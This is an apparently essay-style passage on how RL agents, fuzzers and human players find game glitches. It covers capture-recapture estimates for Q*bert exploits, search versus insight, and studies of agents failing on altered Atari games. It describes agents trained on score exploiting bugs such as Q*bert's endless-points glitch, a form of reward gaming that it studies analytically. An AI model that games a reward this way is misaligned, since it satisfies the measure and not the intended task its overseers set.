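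The agent jumped off to the left and the players to the right, and Atari Compendium lists these as separate bugs. If they are different tricks, the agent and the players found none in common. Another player, FujiSkunk, had seen the blinking platforms for years without being able to exploit them. If seeing them counts as finding a trick, the players found four tricks instead of three.

| Left and right jumps | Seeing the blinking platforms | Players | Agent | Shared | Known in total | Chapman's estimate |
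|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trick | Does not count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Different tricks | Does not count | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Same trick | Counts | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Different tricks | Counts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 |

The estimated number of undiscovered exploits ranges from none to six, depending on how "same" and "found" are defined. The first row is the easiest to defend because the two jumps have the same effect and probably the same cause, and a player who always dies before scoring has not really found a scoring exploit. But nobody has traced both jumps to the same line of code, and someone interested in who first noticed the blinking platforms has good reason to prefer the third row.

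Samuel and colleagues had the same difficulty with much better data. They normally accepted matches between the two lists with one detail missing. When they required ages to match, the estimated death rate more than doubled, mainly because the hospital did not know the age of 46 of its 97 dead. The matching rule affected the result far more than differences in the kinds of accident each list tended to include.

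The Q\*bert samples are also so small that the estimate would mean little even if everyone agreed on the definitions. If the cartridge contained 20 scoring exploits, all equally easy to find, the agent's two finds could be any of 190 pairs, and 3 × 17 = 51 of these pairs include exactly one of the players' three tricks. An overlap of one would therefore occur 27% of the time. With only five exploits, it would occur 60% of the time. A single shared trick is therefore only weak evidence that the cartridge contains five exploits rather than 20.

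### How the estimate goes wrong

Longer lists would reduce the role of luck, but they would not remove bias. The formula assumes that the two samples are independent and that every glitch is equally easy to find. In practice, each glitch has its own chance p of getting onto the players' list and its own chance q of getting onto the agent's. If the lists are long, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate comes out at roughly

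N / (1 + c), with c = cov(p, q) / (p̄ × q̄)

Here N is the true number of glitches, p̄ and q̄ are the two groups' average chances of finding a glitch, and cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive if the glitches players tend to find are also the ones agents tend to find. The estimate is too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative.

For example, suppose a game has 100 glitches. Ten are so easy that every searcher finds them, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 90. Two searchers will then find about 19 glitches each and share about 10.9, and the formula gives

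19 × 19 / 10.9 ≈ 33

instead of 100. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy glitches and reveals very little about the hard ones.

A shared reward has the same effect because it leads both searchers to the same glitches. Learning from the other side does too, since a trick that a language model copies from a wiki counts as shared even though the model's search contributed nothing. All the explanations for a shared find therefore lower the estimate, and we cannot tell from the size of the overlap which of them is correct.

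When the total number of glitches in a game is estimated from the overlap between those found by speedrunners and those found by agents, the two groups' different aims push the estimate up. Speedrunners and agents trained on score may have few glitches in common even if each group has found nearly all the glitches that are useful to it.

Epidemiologists know these problems. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes the same two directions of bias, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* warns that neither independence nor equal chances can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to measure how strongly they depend on each other.

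A third list lets statisticians model the links between pairs of lists. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested this on simulated disease registers, some of which referred cases to one another, much as one glitch hunter might tell another about a trick. In the simulations, only log-linear models fully corrected for the referrals, and even they gave estimates that were too low in the most complicated scenario. For Q\*bert, a third list could come from a fuzzer running on the same cartridge, though the lists would have to be much longer.

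### What goes unreported

Reports missing at random do little harm to the estimate. If players forget half of their finds, n₁ and m both fall by about half, and the estimate stays roughly the same. The estimate becomes less reliable when people are more or less likely to report a glitch because somebody else has found it.

The Shape of Code's *predicting reports of new faults by counting past reports* (2026) discusses this problem in ordinary software, where duplicate reports of a fault can serve as the overlap. Many reporting systems show users similar reports before they submit their own, and users who recognise their problem may not submit another. In KDE, a large collection of free software, about 7% of reports were duplicates. There is no way to correct for the duplicates that people never sent, so the large number of undiscovered faults implied by this low rate may be an overestimate.

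Researchers have a similar reason not to report that an agent used a famous glitch, because the finding isn't new. This makes the reported overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Publicity about an agent's glitch can also prompt players to report it. FujiSkunk described the blinking platforms in the thread only after the agent had made them famous. Other players may have equally vague memories of glitches that no agent has used, but no reason to write them down. Researchers also recognise a glitch more easily when players have already described it, whereas an unfamiliar one may just look like odd play. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

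The glitches reported for agents are a selected sample. Training on score reinforces only the glitches that bring points. Researchers then watch some of the recordings, probably those with the highest scores, and write about what surprises them. The agent's "2" in the table is therefore the number of tricks that the Freiburg researchers thought worth describing, out of an unknown number that their networks triggered.

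Security researchers keep better records, because companies that pay for vulnerability reports also tell the finder when a report is a duplicate. PentesterLab (2026) mentions an automated bug hunter that reportedly found 126 vulnerabilities, of which 35 (28%) were duplicates. Nobody can calculate the equivalent figure for game-playing agents, because nobody has recorded all the glitches they trigger and checked each one against those players already know.

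## Is finding a glitch search or insight?

A complete list of the glitches that agents and players share would not show how they found them. Two people can know the same trick in Q\*bert, one because they happened to fall off the pyramid at the right moment and the other because they worked out how Coily chases the player.

Search here means trying variations and keeping what works. Insight means forming an idea of why something works. Nobody can observe the idea itself, but a person or program that has it should be able to do at least some of the following:

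- explain the glitch, by naming a cause that predicts something nobody has tried yet
- repeat it after a change that leaves the cause intact, such as a later start or different colours on the screen
- transfer it, by using the same idea in another game

Someone who can explain a glitch can't always perform it. Forward and colleagues proposed causes for the glitches in all four Mario games they studied. They reproduced all but three of the glitches from the three older games, but couldn't perform those from Super Mario 64 because, they said, they lacked the skill.

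Insight is also different from creativity. Lehman, Clune and colleagues call a result creative if it is original and effective, and by that standard evolution is creative even though it has no foresight. The Q\*bert glitch that gives endless points also meets that standard, whether or not the agent understood the glitch.

### Insight as a kind of search

Some psychologists hold that insight is a form of search. Simon and Newell set out the best-known version of this view, as it stood in 1970, in *Human Problem Solving*. In their account, a person solves a problem by searching a problem space, which is the mental version of the problem that they build. It contains the situations they consider possible and the steps that lead from one to another.

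Simon and Newell's main example was the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that found proofs in symbolic logic. Finding the same proofs by trying everything would have meant examining 10 to the power of hundreds or thousands of possibilities. Instead, the program used heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps were promising, and typically searched trees of about 50 branches for its harder proofs. Simon and Newell called this insight in two senses, because trial and error led to a sudden solution and because the heuristics kept the trial and error within reason. They saw no conflict between a step-by-step search and the experience of a sudden idea.

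People have to search selectively because they think slowly. According to Simon and Newell, each elementary mental step takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and short-term memory holds only a few symbols. A person who considered one possibility a second would need four days to consider as many possibilities as eien86's program for Prince of Persia examined in one second.

The glitch hunter MUGG's advice to make two things happen at once is a heuristic of this kind, and it seems to be a good one. Forward and colleagues traced 45% of the Mario glitches they listed to errors of "time and state", where the game does things in the wrong order or fails to clear up after an earlier event. This evidence may be somewhat circular, because their list contains only glitches that people found, and people may have looked hardest for timing errors.

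The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which thinkers produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them (often only in their heads), and keep the ones that pass. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) stresses that blind variation need not be random, and admits that he confused the two in earlier work. When OnehundredthCoin tried all 256 possible heights of a squid in Super Mario Bros., his search was systematic but still blind, because he could not tell beforehand which heights would help.

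Critics reply that creative people are guided by what they know. Campbell never defined blindness exactly, so Simonton treats it as a matter of degree. An idea is "sighted" to the extent

s = p × u × v

where p is the chance that the idea comes up straight away, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the person knew this in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. The idea's creativity is

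c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

If an idea has a 10% chance of coming up at first, turns out to be nearly ideal (u = 0.9) and rests on a hunch (v = 0.5), its sightedness is only 0.045 and its creativity is about 0.41.

Simonton's formula gives the highest possible creativity score, 1, to a person who stumbles on something extremely valuable that they had no reason to expect. It therefore ranks a lucky accident above a discovery that someone reasoned their way to. The formula measures how surprising a find is to the finder, but not how well the finder understands it.

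David Perkins, another psychologist, compared difficult searches to prospecting for gold in the Klondike. Good solutions are rare and far apart, much of the ground has no clues about where to dig, and a prospector may be reluctant to leave a spot that yields a little. Programs that search for glitches face the same problems. The submarine in Seaquest that stayed on the sea floor and kept firing was like the prospector who stays at a spot that yields a little. The preparations for reprogramming a Mario game give no clues, since nothing happens until the last one is complete. Perkins thought that searches without clues sometimes require reframing the problem, but he counted reframing as part of a good search.

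### Seeing the problem differently

Other psychologists think that reframing is a separate process. The Gestalt psychologists of the 1920s, whose approach the textbook page *Chapter 10 Problem Solving* summarises, held that a solver has to restructure their representation of the problem. Later researchers added that people get stuck because their initial representation rules out the solution, so every attempt fails until the representation changes.

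A matchstick puzzle named after the psychologist George Katona shows what they mean. The solver sees five equal squares made of 16 sticks and has to move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size. Four separate squares have

4 × 4 = 16

sides, so no two squares in the solution can share a stick. Someone who has not noticed this may shuffle sticks for a long time. Someone who has noticed it will look for sticks that belong to two squares at once.

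*Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports an experiment with 168 people. The researchers gave hints that narrowed the initial search and hints that encouraged a new representation, but neither kind alone had much effect on how many people solved the puzzle. They explain insight as an interplay of search and changes in representation, in which the representation determines the possibilities a person must then search.

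threecreepio's work on the original Super Mario Bros. fits this account well. No combination of enemies from a first playthrough would have worked, however long the search had gone on. The way out was to remember the Buzzy Beetles of the second.

A defender of search can correctly reply that threecreepio had been searching too small a space, and that a program allowed to continue into the second playthrough might have found the beetle without restructuring anything. People can notice that they have been leaving something out, but somebody would have had to give the program that larger space, because training does not widen the limits that researchers set for an agent.

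### The tests applied to agents and players

The tests for insight do not depend on which of these theories is right, because they examine what the finder can do afterwards. Here is how some of the cases fare:

- The Freiburg agent triggered the Q\*bert point bug in only 8 of 30 almost identical games, so it could not repeat it reliably.
- ChildOfCv explained the bug by a countdown at address $D0 that never reaches zero, which anyone could check by looking at the memory.
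- The hide-and-seek seekers could repeat box surfing in arenas that kept changing, but nobody tested whether they could transfer it.
- Go-Explore stored its routes to the treasure-room curse as recordings, which contain nothing that could adapt to a change.
- The program that rediscovered the spike jump in Celeste from random buttons had no way to apply it to another level.
- 8BitPlumber and KingKappa transferred a crash from one Mario game to another by working out which slot the firebar had to occupy.
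- The language model that found the NetHack crash applied a familiar kind of programming error to a new program, which is transfer unless it had read about that very crash.

Asking for an explanation is an unfair test of the trained agents, because their networks output only button presses or movements, and their makers never rewarded them for saying why something worked. An agent that can't explain a glitch may still have some idea of its cause. Repeating the glitch under changed conditions is a fairer test, because an agent can do that just by playing.

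### Small changes to familiar games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a large-scale test of this kind in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents trained on 17 ordinary Atari games, most for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and stopped the training. They then changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Each agent played every version 30 times.

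The researchers wanted changes that would make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. To test their changes, they recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128, though the paper also gives this number as 134. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15.

The table gives some of the scores, first for the ordinary game and then for the altered one. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the training method OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. IMPALA is another training method, used here with a more complex network.

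| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the player | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
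| Space Invaders | Shields three pixels further right | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which Blüml and colleagues attribute partly to tiredness. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learned from screen images, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

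Blüml and colleagues measure the change as

((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

where M is the score in the ordinary game, M′ the score in the altered game, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in each. In Kangaroo this gives people an improvement of about 430% and the PPO agent a drop of 100%. The percentages hide how differently the two started. The people were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while the agent had been scoring almost 30 times as much as they did.

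Pong provides the clearest evidence about what the policies had learned. In the ordinary game, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can tell the ball's height from the opponent's position. When the opponent stopped moving, the PPO agent went from winning easily to losing badly, even though the ball was still visible. A player with an accurate idea of how the ball moves would hardly have needed to watch the opponent. Breakout provides similar evidence, since the colour of the paddle doesn't affect where the ball goes.

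The zero in Kangaroo is harder to interpret. The player can score by punching monkeys or by climbing to a baby kangaroo, and the agents had learned to prefer the monkeys. Removing the monkeys therefore removed the agents' main source of points. The agents may have understood punching well without learning how else to score.

The general decline also has exceptions. When Blüml and colleagues replaced the hero of Asterix with his friend Obelix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much as in the original, but that accounts for only a small part of the increase.

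### What the altered games leave open

The study tested ordinary play and did not include Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge, or any agents trained with evolution strategies. Its results make it more plausible that the Freiburg agent's route depended on accidental features of the screen, but they are not direct evidence of this.

People had an advantage because they could learn during the test. A game of Freeway lasts 2 minutes 16 seconds, so someone with 15 minutes could play the altered version six times, whereas the agents could not learn from one game to the next. A sample page for the study's participants also includes the sentence "All cars are stopped". A stricter comparison would keep the change secret and count only each person's first altered game. Alternatively, the researchers could let the agents train on the altered game for 15 minutes, though that would add only 54,000 frames to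 their 200 million.

Some of the agents' weakness comes from how they receive information. Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents on simplified pictures that showed only the objects' positions. These agents coped with the red paddle in Breakout and still won at Pong, but scored nothing in Kangaroo when its dangers were removed.

A follow-up went further. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the position of each object relative to the player:

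relative position = position of the object − position of the player

In Asterix, when positions are measured from the hero, a cauldron in column 5 with the hero in column 0 looks the same to the agent as a cauldron in column 9 with the hero in column 4. In tests on 13 games, agents with relative positions lost 4% of their score when the games changed, compared with 30% for agents with ordinary screen coordinates. The training method was the same for both. But the researchers supplied the idea that distance from the player matters more than place on the screen, by building it into the input. They also point out that their Atari results show only that the agents cope when a whole scene shifts.

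Some agents learn an explicit model of the game, a network that predicts what will happen next, but playing well does not prove that the model is accurate. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze such models after training and trained new policies on them. These policies performed worse than the agents the models came from. The models also made mistakes about the ball, which suggests that they had not properly learned the most important object in Pong.

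Researchers could apply the same approach to the Q\*bert bug by running the policy that exploits it in a version of the game with differently coloured cubes. The colour should not matter if ChildOfCv's explanation is right. In a second version, they could move Coily up one row shortly before the round ends, so that the policy's usual moves no longer trigger the bug. An agent that understood Coily's role would ignore the colours and lure Coily back into place. The researchers would have to alter the original program while it runs, as Blüml and colleagues did, because a rewritten game such as those in *JAXtari* would probably not contain the bug.

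### People stumble on glitches too

One could object that the comparison holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. LuigiSidekick was not looking for a glitch when Super Mario Bros. 2 crashed, and FujiSkunk ran into the Q\*bert bug while trying to start the next round early. Even deliberate glitch hunting can be almost blind, since Forward and colleagues report that some hunters repeat the same actions over and over in case something goes wrong.

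The objection holds for triggering a glitch. Chance plays a large part for both people and agents, and a story about a clever idea may have been tidied up afterwards. Lehman, Clune and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a result was more predictable than it was. This bias makes box surfing look obvious once someone has explained it, and makes a speedrunner's lucky find look planned once the speedrunner knows the cause.

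Hunters can learn from an explanation when to stop looking, which they cannot learn from further attempts. Forward and colleagues mention a speedrunner who got through a level of Super Mario 64 in a way that others tried to recreate. The accepted explanation is that a cosmic ray flipped a single bit in the console's memory. If so, players cannot reproduce the trick by practicing with the controller.

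Fuzzers provide the strongest evidence that many glitches need little insight. Antithesis's fuzzer reached the Minus World in Super Mario Bros., one of the most famous glitches, without being told anything about walls or pipes. Fuzzers also complete ordinary levels quickly. *Nyx-Net* (2021) reports that an older fuzzer, IJON, took about 47 minutes to complete the first level of Super Mario, while the fastest setting of Nyx-Net, which continues from saved states, took just over four. However, the fastest setting never completed level 2-1, and two slower ones completed it in only one of three runs.

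These programs receive some help. Antithesis's fuzzer had three hints about Mario's position and the level. *AIJon* (2026) describes a language model that provides such hints by reading the code of Super Mario Bros. and marking where the fuzzer should look. The researchers still tell the model that a level ends at its rightmost point and that the fuzzer should recognise each new height Mario reaches.

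Hints like these reflect an idea of how the game works, but none of them concerns the cause of a glitch. The fuzzer's success therefore shows that a person can also slip through the wall near the end of World 1-2 without any insight. It is weaker evidence about glitches that take many preparatory steps, because a fuzzer guided by Mario's position does not prioritize the states that lead to them.

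### Noticing, explaining and using a glitch

To notice that something has gone wrong, an observer needs some expectation of what should have happened. A program can make predictions, as the search program GowU did, and a large prediction error can draw attention to a strange screen. But GowU also made large errors in ordinary rooms it had not visited before. Telling a glitch from a new room requires an idea of what the designers intended. Staff at Antithesis had such an idea when they saw a room on the map of Metroid that did not exist in the game.

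A programmer could write down some of these expectations in advance, for example that no level has a negative number or that a character never stands inside a wall. The computer could then detect violations without any insight of its own, but only of the kinds the programmer had thought of. Hardly anyone would have thought to check whether the platforms in Q\*bert keep blinking after a round ends.

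Explaining a glitch requires insight by definition, because it means having an idea of the cause, but people often reach that idea through search. A program could run OnehundredthCoin's test of the 256 squid heights unattended, but choosing among the results required knowing what a change in the code would let a player do.

Whether using a glitch requires insight depends on how soon it brings a reward. The Q\*bert bug brings points immediately, so training could reinforce it without any insight. Forward and colleagues describe a glitch in Super Mario 64 that brings no benefit until the player completes a series of moves. When Mario comes near a character called Koopa the Quick, the game prepares a race to a flagpole, but if Mario is in the air, it does not start the race until he lands. Players worked out that they could fly past Koopa, travel from cannon to cannon without touching the ground,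 and land at the flagpole. The race then starts as Mario lands and ends with a time of zero seconds.

Each cannon shot before the landing looks like a detour, and a player who lands too early gains nothing. A fuzzer could find the same route if it saved states in which the game had prepared the race but not yet started the clock, but someone would first have to realise that those states were worth saving.
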